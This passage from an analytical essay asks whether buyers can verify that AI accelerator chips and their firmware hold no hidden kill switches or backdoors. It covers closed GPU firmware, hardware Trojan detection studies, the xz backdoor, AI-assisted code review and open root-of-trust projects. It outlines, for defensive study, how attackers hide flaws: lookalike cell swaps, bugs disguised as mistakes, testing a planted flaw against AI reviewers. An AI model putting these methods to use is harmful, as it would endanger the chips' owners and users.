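The kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, are an exception. NVIDIA publishes their source code with every driver release, and Blackwell and later chips work only with this open version. An owner can compile and install the modules, so nobody has to prove that the source matches NVIDIA's own binary. But the open driver then loads the closed GSP firmware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that NVIDIA had extracted 62 megabytes of this firmware from its proprietary driver and added it to the standard Linux firmware collection, covering three generations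 of consumer cards.

NVIDIA has shown little sign that it intends to open the rest. In the thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* on its developer forum, a user asked about other parts of the driver, and the person who replied was "not aware of any plans" to publish more. To learn what the security processors do, Gu and colleagues had to watch the messages passing between the driver and the chip and compare them with NVIDIA's patents. They could not determine the exact order in which some of the processors start.

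The vendors' licences also restrict reverse engineering. A licence from NVIDIA (2024), which Lenovo distributes with GPU firmware, covers "binaries or other encrypted data" and forbids customers to reverse engineer anything in binary form. The wording leaves unclear which files, if any, are encrypted. This matters to an inspector because an expert can take apart an unencrypted binary with enough effort, but cannot read an encrypted one without the key. An intelligence agency would probably ignore the licence, but a commercial laboratory working for a foreign buyer would want NVIDIA's permission.

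AMD's position is similar. The licence for its GPU microcode, which Debian (2023) reproduces, allows redistribution only as binaries and prohibits reverse engineering. In 2024, after public complaints from the start-up Tiny Corp, AMD published documentation for the firmware that schedules work on some of its consumer GPUs. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* reported that AMD had also decided to release the source code for this firmware. The source code would help inspectors, but it would cover only one component of a consumer product. For its MI350X and MI355X accelerators, AMD lists separate versions for the root of trust, the main firmware image, the management controller, the remote management software and several supporting chips. A buyer who asked for a review of "the firmware" would need to specify which of these to include.

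A vendor could let outsiders rebuild its firmware without publishing the source code, as Kaspersky does for its products at its transparency centres. NVIDIA or AMD could do the same if it gave inspectors the source code, build tools and exact instructions for every signed component, including those that other companies wrote.

The inspector would then have to trust or check the permanent boot code and the circuits around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for thoroughly vetted open-source designs for the hardware that controls start-up. Scanning a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design is harder, and the paper lists it as a problem that still needs research.

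## Can inspectors find a function that was meant to stay hidden?

If a vendor lets inspectors rebuild every piece of firmware and every file matches, the inspectors know they are reading the right code. They still have to recognise any harmful function in it, and whoever planted one may have spent months disguising it.

### Flaws that look like mistakes

Inspectors would spot a command named "disable" the first time they read the code, so a careful attacker would be more likely to leave out a check. In a governed AI chip, for instance, the code that reads messages from a location server might not verify their length, so an overlong message could crash the chip. The omission would look like the careless programming that British inspectors found at Huawei.

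The Underhanded C Contest, held occasionally between 2005 and 2015, asked entrants to write short programs that would pass a careful reading but misbehave in a specified way. If a reader did find the flaw, it had to look like an honest mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control organisation, helped to set the last problem, in which two countries that inspect each other's warheads need a program to compare a radiation measurement with a reference. Both countries would read the source code, and entrants had to write a version that would accept a fake warhead.

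The winner, Linus Åkesson, relied on two conflicting definitions of one name, "float_t". One file defined it as an eight-byte number, while another took its definition from the standard mathematics library, which on many computers makes it a four-byte number. On those computers, one part of the program stored the measurements in one format and another part read them in the other, so the comparison used the wrong values. Each file looks correct on its own, and a reader who noticed the clash would probably think it was an honest mistake.

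The contest shows that such code is possible, but not how often it would get past a reviewer. In a related experiment, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average, each developer found between two and three, and nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. These were ordinary flaws that nobody had tried to disguise, in a program far smaller than an accelerator's firmware. But the reviewers were freelancers working alone, and a government laboratory with good search tools and several months would probably do better.

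Disguising a backdoor as a missing check is also risky for the attacker. Anyone who finds the missing check can exploit it, so a government that plants one in a popular chip exposes its own country's data centres too. It could avoid this by requiring a secret key to use the function, but that is much harder to explain as an accident. Nobody took the xz backdoor, which an engineer discovered in a widely used Linux component in 2024, for a mistake. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of proving intent when they find a sophisticated backdoor than a simple omission.

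A buyer may not need to know the motive to fix the problem, because a repair removes the function either way. The motive matters more when the buyer decides whether to accept the vendor's next update.

### What buyers found with their own tests

Buyers can also test a product without seeing any source code. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, took two electric buses inside a mountain, where rock blocked radio signals, and examined how they communicated. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

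Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and run diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates over the air.

The test did not show that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to. Ruter also found that nobody could drive the bus remotely and that its cameras were not connected to the internet. Yutong said it used the data for maintenance and followed local law. Remote updates are common in modern vehicles, so "backdoor" is probably the wrong word for what Ruter found. But Ruter learned how far the manufacturer's access went, and it could respond by putting a firewall between the bus and the manufacturer and checking updates before they reached the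 bus.

The evidence about solar equipment is weaker. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts who take apart equipment connected to the power grid had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which convert solar panels' output into a form the grid can use. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Nobody has published a technical report that would let others check the finding.

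An undocumented radio is worth investigating because it could let someone bypass the owner's firewall, but its presence does not show why it was installed. A manufacturer might use one circuit board in several models and leave an unneeded radio on some of them. The same Reuters report described a November 2024 incident in which someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, and linked it to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. If that account is right, a supplier's remote access can cause harm without a government plot.

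Both kinds of test work best on functions that communicate. A buyer of AI chips could run a similar test fairly cheaply by putting a server on an isolated network, recording everything it tries to send, and comparing the components on its circuit boards with the vendor's parts list. This could reveal an unexpected message to the vendor or an undeclared radio. It would miss a function that stays silent until a certain date, or one that listens for a command nobody sends during the test.

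### Changes in the circuits

A hardware Trojan is harder to find than a flaw in firmware and impossible to remove with an update. An attacker might create one by adding logic in an empty part of the chip, replacing one component with another, or changing the chemical treatment of the silicon so that a transistor behaves differently but keeps its shape. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a Trojan that activates only under very rare conditions. To find one regardless of what triggers it, inspectors have to look at the circuits themselves.

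*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports one of the few complete public trials of whether inspectors can find hidden changes to a chip. The team used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with minimum feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Thorben Moos had designed the chips for a doctorate, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips. Nobody could modify the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. An inspector comparing the chips with the files would see much the same mismatch either way.

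The changes were to standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that perform simple logical operations on a chip. Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions, 40 in all among 3.4 million cells. Some made it look as if the factory had added a working cell where the design had only filler, and others as if it had replaced one working cell with another. The rest of the team did not know what Moos had changed or where. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and joined thousands of images. Software then compared every cell with the design file.

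| Feature size | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replacements on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 517 untouched cells. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms, and on the smallest chip a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. A few hundred false alarms are tolerable because an analyst can recheck each flagged cell, but a missed Trojan is much more serious because nobody has a reason to look at it again.

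Puschner and colleagues hoped that a better microscope and better software would help at 28 nm. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to remove most of the noise, then compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. At 28 nm, five pairs of cells had different functions but identical patterns of vias. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each. In most of these pairs, one cell passes a signal on and the other reverses it.

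An attacker could use such a pair to defeat a chip's permission checks. Dorschel and colleagues swapped just two cells in the 28 nm design of a small processor called Ibex, and the circuit that checks a program's permissions then always granted permission. Any program could have read the secret keys in protected memory. They tested this only in simulation, but the swap needed no new wiring, and they considered it undetectable in images of this kind.

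Their method is also better than the original at finding Trojans, and it caught all 40 changes that Moos had made at random. But it would probably miss a change that an expert had chosen to defeat it, and a hostile government would be more likely to make that kind of change.

A chip designer can largely close this gap by avoiding cells that have a lookalike. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine such cell types from their 28 nm design, which increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. If someone at the factory then substituted one of the excluded cells, it would look different from the cell that belonged there. Only the designer can take this precaution, and only before manufacture, so a buyer could request it for the next generation of chips but not for chips already made.

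Current AI accelerators are made on processes called 4 nm and 3 nm, which produce far denser circuits than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink. The prediction is reasonable, but the evidence is limited because they had only one 28 nm chip and nothing newer.

Size is another obstacle. Puschner and colleagues examined just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, whereas NVIDIA's H100 covers 814 square millimetres. At the same pace, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph a single H100. Specialised microscopes working in parallel could reduce this to a practical length of time, although the H100's smaller features also require sharper images. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample of a shipment.

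Both studies assume that the design can be trusted and that any tampering happens at the factory or on the way to it. That assumption fits NVIDIA's position, because it designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan. But a foreign buyer who fears that Washington could pressure NVIDIA suspects the designer. If NVIDIA had put a kill switch in the design, even perfect images of the chip would match the design file, and inspectors would confirm only that the factory had followed the design.

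The inspectors would therefore need a reference they had good reason to trust. They would have to read the circuit description that NVIDIA's engineers wrote, satisfy themselves that it contained nothing harmful, and show that the layout sent to the factory came from it. They would have to do the same for the blocks in the chip that came from other companies. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" for verification features built into AI chips.

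### How AI has changed inspection

Until recently, the number of skilled reviewers was the main limit on any review. By late 2026, AI had loosened that limit considerably for software and cryptography. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Its researchers also used the model to look for mathematical weaknesses in published encryption methods.

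According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, Claude took 60 hours to halve the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also made attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. Experts had reviewed both algorithms for years without finding these weaknesses. Each result cost about $100,000, and neither affected any system in use.

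At roughly that price, countries that could never staff a centre like the one in Banbury could afford serious inspection. Reviewers would also have much less reason to read only a sample of a large product. But the buyer would still need the vendor's permission, and a vendor that makes visitors read source code on a locked screen is unlikely to let them copy it into an AI system, particularly one that runs on somebody else's servers. The vendor could provide a model in its own reading room, but then the buyer would have to trust that model.

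AI is finding software flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026. An AI review of an accelerator's firmware might also produce a long list of flaws, most of them probably accidental. The buyer would learn that the chip was insecure in many small ways, but not whether any of the flaws were deliberate.

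These successes are also weak evidence of how often AI would find something that an expert had hidden from it, because nobody designed HAWK to defeat Claude. An attacker who plants a flaw can run the best available models on the code before shipping it, and keep revising until the models find nothing. But inspectors can use the better models of 2028 to recheck firmware that passed every model in 2026, so an attacker who wants the function to stay hidden for the life of the chip has to worry about later models too.

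### An old suspicion about the NSA

In October 2026 AI helped settle one of cryptography's longest-running suspicions. Since 2000 an American federal standard has included elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages and agree on keys. Each curve depends on a starting number, or seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explaining where it came from.

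The standard's procedure scrambles each seed to produce part of the curve, so nobody could choose a curve and work backwards to its seed. But the agency could have tried an enormous number of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

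The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the NSA, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas forgot the wording and died in 2023. Later that year, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who found the original phrases, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.

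The story was wrong. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase theory, and the model solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time, tried them as a seed, and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. The seed for P-256, the best-known curve, was the 1,842nd tried in a run that started at 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997.

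Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the result. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he also worked out how much room for manipulation remained. If the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The most worrying theoretical attack anyone had described used a choice among 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concluded that the NSA had too little freedom to build in a backdoor of that kind.

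The program should have produced about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why it skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 candidates is more than enough to cover this gap, so the conclusion does not depend on explaining it.

This answers the old suspicion about as well as anything could, because anyone can run the program and get the same seeds without trusting Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA. It also rules out the opportunity for tampering, so nobody has to judge the NSA's motives. The NSA could have prevented more than two decades of doubt by keeping the few lines of code that generated the seeds. An audit of chip firmware can rarely remove the need for trust or rule out the opportunity for tampering, but a vendor could apply the same idea by recording how it generated any number it has to choose freely, such as a constant in its encryption code.

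The answer probably changed few experts' minds, because most already trusted the curves. Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns beforehand and that the theories appealed mainly to non-specialists. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, still thinks that the lack of an explanation had reduced trust somewhat. *'Jerry Solinas deserves a raise' with Steve Weis* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2023) predicted that once somebody found an English phrase behind the seeds, "nobody serious" would still worry about their origin. The real explanation may well have the same effect, but it did not make people trust the NSA.

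On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other parts of the US government announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no immediate, widespread threat but withheld the details. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA was the agency supplying the most useful technical information, though much of the cryptography community regards it as malicious. Two days after the announcement, Wang (2026) speculated in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the NSA had known of a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves for at least 11 years.

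Wang's evidence is circumstantial and comes partly from which algorithms the NSA approved for secret information in 2015. The theory is unrelated to the seeds, since it covers Curve25519, a popular curve that the NSA did not create. But it appeared only seven weeks after the mystery of the seeds was solved. People who distrusted the agency had found a different reason to do so, one that no explanation of the seeds could have addressed.

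### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should make a buyer less suspicious. How much less depends on p, the buyer's estimate before the inspection of the probability that the chip contains a hidden function, and d, the probability that the inspectors would find such a function if it were there.

A buyer might think a chip design has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden function, and that inspectors would find such a function half the time. Out of 1,000 equally suspicious designs, 100 would contain a hidden function. The inspectors would catch 50 of these and give clean reports to the other 50 and to all 900 harmless designs. So 50 of the 950 clean reports would be wrong, and a clean report should lower the buyer's estimate to about 5 percent.

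The general formula is:

suspicion after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the probability that a hidden function exists and the inspectors miss it. The denominator is the total probability of a clean report, whether or not a hidden function exists. With the same report and the same chance of detection, a buyer who initially thinks a hidden function is 60 percent likely ends at about 43 percent.

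| Detection chance | Buyer who starts at 10% | Buyer who starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 57% |
| 50% | 5% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Two reasonable buyers can therefore agree on the quality of an inspection and still make opposite decisions. The more suspicious buyer's estimate of the risk falls by 17 percentage points, compared with five for the other buyer, but the remaining 43 percent is still far too high for a data centre that a government depends on. To lower that estimate to 5 percent, the inspectors would need a detection chance of over 96 percent.

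The chance of detection, d, is hard to estimate. Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 changes, which suggests 92 percent, but Moos had placed those changes at random. If an attacker used cells that look identical, the chance of detecting them from the same images might be close to zero. The estimate should be for a function that a capable opponent designed to evade this inspection, and nobody has measured that for an AI accelerator.

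Limited access also lowers d. Suppose a hidden function has a 60 percent chance of being in the firmware and a 40 percent chance of being in the circuits. If inspectors see only the firmware and would find half of what is hidden there, the detection chance for the whole chip is 30 percent. If they find nothing, the buyer who began at 10 percent ends at about 7 percent. Readers of a report on a thorough review of one layer can easily think the review achieved more than it did.

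Repeating the inspection helps if the teams are likely to miss different things. If five independent reviews each had a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden function and all found nothing, even the buyer who started at 60 percent would put the chance that one exists at about 4.5 percent. But five teams that visit the same reading room, see the same files and use the same AI model may all overlook the same function, in which case the fifth clean report adds almost nothing to the first. A buyer would learn more from a second team with different access, such as one that photographs the circuits while the first reads the firmware.

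The formula also assumes that inspectors return a clean report whenever the chip is harmless. But reports on large products nearly always list flaws, and some of those flaws could be deliberate. A buyer who already distrusts the vendor may treat each flaw as a possible backdoor, while a more trusting buyer may see ordinary bugs. The same report could then make the first buyer more suspicious and the second less so.

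## Open firmware and open chip designs

When a vendor publishes its source code, it no longer controls who inspects the code, when, or with what tools. A foreign government can have its own experts review the code without arranging access through the vendor. Those experts can run it through any AI model and publish what they find.

Publishing a chip's firmware source code lets outsiders read it. If the vendor also publishes its build tools and instructions, they can rebuild the firmware and compare it with the official release. If the chip accepts the owner's signing key, the owner can also install a modified version, though many products with open code don't allow this. Even when the code is public, few people may read obscure firmware for an expensive chip.

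### Which layers are already open

Four open projects cover parts of a server or the chips inside it.

| Project | What it covers | Who runs it | In products in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Root of trust, as a separate chip | lowRISC, a British non-profit, with Google and other partners | Yes, in Chromebooks |
| Caliptra | Root of trust, as a block inside a larger chip | CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs | AMD, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it |
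| OpenBMC | Firmware for managing a server remotely | The Linux Foundation | Yes, in servers from IBM and others |
| coreboot | Firmware that starts the main processor | Volunteers and companies, under the Software Freedom Conservancy | Yes, in Chromebooks and some other computers |

OpenTitan is the most complete example of an open security chip on sale. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing it had reached the market after seven years of work. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton produces the chip, and Google expected to start using it in its own data centres later that year. More than 275 people have contributed to the code, and the project runs over 40,000 automated tests every night.

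OpenTitan's ownership transfer feature is directly relevant to the fear of foreign control because it lets a new owner take over the right to authorise firmware, so nobody else has to co-sign updates. On a governed AI chip, it would also let the owner remove a location check.

Caliptra is more relevant to accelerators because chip designers can build it into a large processor. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists GPUs among the intended uses. The four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. According to CHIPS Alliance's specification for the project, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to also demand it from their chip suppliers. These are plans, so a buyer would still need to ask whether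 a particular chip contains Caliptra.

OpenBMC and coreboot are open firmware for the server that houses the accelerator. OpenBMC runs on the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart the server or replace its firmware remotely. Anyone who controls it can turn the machine off, so a buyer who inspects only the accelerator could miss a kill switch in the controller. coreboot prepares the main processor and memory before the operating system starts. On recent Intel processors it still relies on a closed binary from Intel for some of that work, so even a computer with open startup firmware may run code that its owner cannot read.

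### What a S.A.F.E. report tells a buyer

The Open Compute Project, in which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, offers a compromise for firmware that stays closed. Under its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, a vendor shows its source code to a security firm from an approved list, and the public gets a short report.

The programme grew out of what large buyers were already doing. A former Microsoft security chief, writing for IOActive (2023), one of the reviewing firms, recalls that Microsoft's cloud business bought only devices with clean security reports. Its reviewers and the vendors repeated the tests and repairs until the reports were clean. Inspection clearly affected what Microsoft bought, but most governments, unlike Microsoft, do not buy enough hardware to make vendors cooperate.

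*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes how a review works. The reviewer first works out who might attack the device and how, then reads the firmware's source code. Deeper reviews also examine the trust relationships between components, or test the chip against physical attacks. The vendor fixes the flaws and the reviewer checks the fixes. The review doesn't pass or fail products, and nothing is published unless the vendor asks for it. However, a vendor can't claim S.A.F.E. endorsement without publishing the short report, and the reviewer can refuse to write one if the vendor has withheld too much information.

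The vendor also chooses the reviewer, which is a conflict of interest. Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets rules to limit this. A vendor must not control its reviewer, and reviewers must not be affiliated with businesses that sell vulnerabilities. The project can also drop a reviewer for bad work, such as endorsing firmware with passwords written into the code.

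The first version of Caliptra went through this process, and Microsoft, which commissioned the review, let outsiders see far more than usual. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers version 0.9, which the firm examined in August and September 2023. The review covered the permanent boot code, the first program it loads, and the firmware that then serves the rest of the chip. According to the full report (NCC Group, 2023), two consultants spent 30 person-days on testing, with two colleagues overseeing them, and reported 26 vulnerabilities. In October they checked the fixes, found a new issue, and confirmed by the 13th that the developers had correctly fixed everything.

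A reader can learn a good deal from this, including how hard the reviewers looked and what they were asked to find. Thirty person-days is a reasonable effort for one small block, but would cover little of the firmware in an entire accelerator. Microsoft asked, for example, whether an attacker could bypass the firmware check or work out a secret key from the chip's physical behaviour. It did not ask NCC Group to look for a function that Caliptra's own developers had hidden. The reviewers might have noticed one anyway, but a clean result would be little evidence of how well they would have done if asked to look for one.

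The public normally sees much less. IOActive (2026) offers vendors a confidential final report and a signed short one for publication. The short report names the vendor, the device and the firmware version, summarises the scope, and gives each vulnerability a severity score and a brief description. According to Kondziela and colleagues, a vendor that has fixed every flaw may have no issues to list. Someone who saw only that short report might never learn how many flaws the reviewers had found.

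Its most useful entry for a suspicious buyer is a hash of the firmware, because an independent firm signs it. A buyer could compare it with the firmware on the chip without relying on the vendor alone for the reference value. But the framework does not tell reviewers to rebuild the firmware, so the signature does not prove that the hash belongs to the code they read.

The information that buyers of a governed chip need most may stay confidential. The framework calls for reviewers to describe sensitive functions, including remote updates and "command and control functionality", so that customers can judge the risk. That description is close to a list of who can do what to the chip from outside, but the short report is not required to include it. The project could add it to the public file without exposing any source code.

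The vendor may also delay publication, typically for up to 90 days, while it fixes a serious flaw. This is normal practice and protects existing customers, but a new buyer could choose a product during that time without knowing about the flaw.

The programme already covers some closed and partly closed products. AMI, which supplies firmware to server makers, published short reports in 2024 on its startup firmware and its server-management firmware. Until recently, though, S.A.F.E. gave vendors no specific standard to build towards. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project released a companion set of requirements for each type of device, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

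### How much of NVIDIA's and AMD's software is open

NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules in 2022, under licences that let anyone change and redistribute it. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement, without giving a reason, that user-level software such as CUDA, which programmers use to run calculations on the chip, would stay closed.

Some Linux users think NVIDIA revealed very little by opening its driver. In *Open Source?*, cypherpunks2 (2025), a pseudonymous commenter on the news site LWN, argues that NVIDIA first moved the code that controls the chip at a low level into the GSP firmware, and could then open the driver "without revealing anything new about the GPU's inner workings". In its announcement, NVIDIA credits the gradual introduction of the GSP over the previous year with making the release possible, which supports this order of events but does not establish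 the motive. An open driver is still useful because an owner can see what it sends to the closed firmware, though not what the firmware then does.

Owners of NVIDIA's newest chips can read more of the driver, but they can no longer avoid the closed firmware it runs on. On some older chips, they could use the proprietary modules with the GSP firmware switched off, a mode that NVIDIA still lists among the differences between the proprietary and open modules. Blackwell and later chips need the open modules, which cannot run without that firmware.

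Some of that closed code runs on small control processors inside NVIDIA's chips. Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* says the most trusted programs on these processors have access to "pretty much everything on the chip". The hardware checks their signatures, so the owner cannot replace them. Inspectors also cannot assume that everything in a public repository is readable source code. In 2023 Linux developers extracted prebuilt boot loader binaries from NVIDIA's open repository, according to a note that Phoronix reproduced.

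NVIDIA has released the open-source monitoring agent it promised. Version 1.2.1 came out on 28 April under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (NVIDIA, 2026), and newer versions have followed. An operator can build the agent from source and send the data to its own server. The published code covers only the part that runs on the customer's machine.

NVIDIA's engineers are also helping to write Nova, a driver in the Linux kernel. In March 2026, Hubbard submitted changes (*gpu*, 2026) that would let Nova run Hopper and Blackwell chips. Nova still hands control to NVIDIA's signed firmware at startup. An outsider has used reverse engineering to produce another driver, which is meant to lift restrictions on video encoding and virtualisation, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026). A government that wanted a lasting restriction would be unwise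 to put it in the driver and would probably choose the signed firmware, which outsiders can inspect least.

AMD opens more of the software above the chip. Its kernel driver is part of standard Linux, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source. But AMD's firmware is mostly closed, like NVIDIA's. In 2023, Phoronix compared the files in the standard Linux firmware collection and found that AMD's took up 80 megabytes for all its GPUs from more than a decade, while three generations of NVIDIA's GSP firmware took up 62 megabytes. File size is a crude measure, but the difference is consistent with AMD leaving more of the work to a driver that outsiders can read.

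### The xz backdoor

Supporters of open code often claim that hidden functions cannot survive long in public. The best-known recent test of this claim is xz Utils, a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. One unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new releases.

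The attack came in two releases in February and March 2024. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in what looked like sample files for testing the compression software. Jia Tan left the instructions for unpacking it out of the public repository, where people normally read the code, and added them only to the packaged archives from which Linux distributors built their versions. On some systems, the finished library then interfered with SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on the machine without logging in.

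Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring database performance on a test version of Debian Linux, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He had also seen odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to xz and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux and versions that take new software immediately, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

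People who favour openness point out that Freund needed nobody's permission to take the library apart, compare it with its source and tell everyone the same day. Other volunteers then went through everything Jia Tan had contributed. If the same delay had appeared in a closed product, he could have done little more than complain to the vendor, which might itself have been responsible.

Sceptics answer that no one found the backdoor by reading the code. Jia Tan had worked in public for more than two years, and a slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed. Openness also helped the attacker, because a stranger could earn a maintainer's trust without ever showing their face or proof of identity.

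Both accounts are accurate. The case supports the modest claim that openness lets outsiders quickly find and prove the cause of strange behaviour once somebody notices it. It gives much less reason to expect readers to spot a well-hidden function before anything looks wrong. One discovery also cannot show how often such attacks succeed, because nobody can count the backdoors that are still hidden.

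An AI chip vendor would not let an anonymous volunteer sign its firmware releases, but the foreign buyer suspects the vendor itself. The vendor could copy Jia Tan's method by adding something to the release that is missing from the public code. Rebuilding the firmware from that code would catch the addition, just as comparing the xz archives with the repository could have caught Jia Tan's. Inspectors should also be wary of binary files that come with readable code, including files supposedly there only for testing.

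### From a published design to a finished chip

Chip designers describe circuits in a language much like software, and OpenTitan and Caliptra publish these descriptions. To make a chip, engineers use software to convert the description into millions of standard cells, arrange and connect the cells in a layout, and send the layout to a factory. The cell designs usually belong to the factory or its suppliers, who keep them confidential. Two honest companies could also produce quite different layouts from the same public description. The public therefore cannot rebuild the layout and check that it matches, as an inspector can with a firmware file.

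Someone could also alter the chip at the factory without changing the public code. Dorschel and colleagues showed in simulation that swapping two cells could defeat the permission checks in Ibex, which is OpenTitan's main processor. Nobody has suggested that Nuvoton altered the OpenTitan chips it makes, but reading the OpenTitan repository could not rule it out.

*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes attacking production chips with lasers and trying to recover secret keys from their electrical activity. Google and lowRISC took part, and the test tools are public, so another laboratory could repeat the work. The tests examine whether someone who steals a chip could break its protections. They do not check whether the chip's circuits match the published design.

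The published design still helps anyone who makes that comparison, because the buyer's own engineers can read the circuit description that the layout is supposed to follow. Google notes that a company could also manufacture OpenTitan itself, so a buyer with enough money could choose a factory it trusts. Few buyers could do that with an AI accelerator, even if a vendor gave them the whole design.

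Governments that want to regulate chips, like foreign buyers, need to know that the manufactured chips match the design that was inspected. Scher and Thiergart note that checks built into chips work only if the manufactured chips contain the right mechanisms and resist tampering. A factory that could secretly add a kill switch could also leave out a location check.

The processor beside an open root of trust can still be closed. Caliptra can measure the accelerator's firmware, check who signed it and report the results, but like attestation generally, it does not evaluate what the firmware does. A dishonest chip designer might also build a path around Caliptra, or interfere with it through the power and clock signals that the surrounding chip supplies.

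Caliptra would still let outsiders read the design of the part that produces the attestation report, which buyers currently have to take on trust. NVIDIA helped found the project, but its Hopper and Blackwell chips start from NVIDIA's own security processor, according to the Linux kernel documentation. According to CHIPS Alliance, a newer version of Caliptra also supports ownership transfer, which could let a customer help decide which code the chip accepts.

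### Why vendors keep firmware closed

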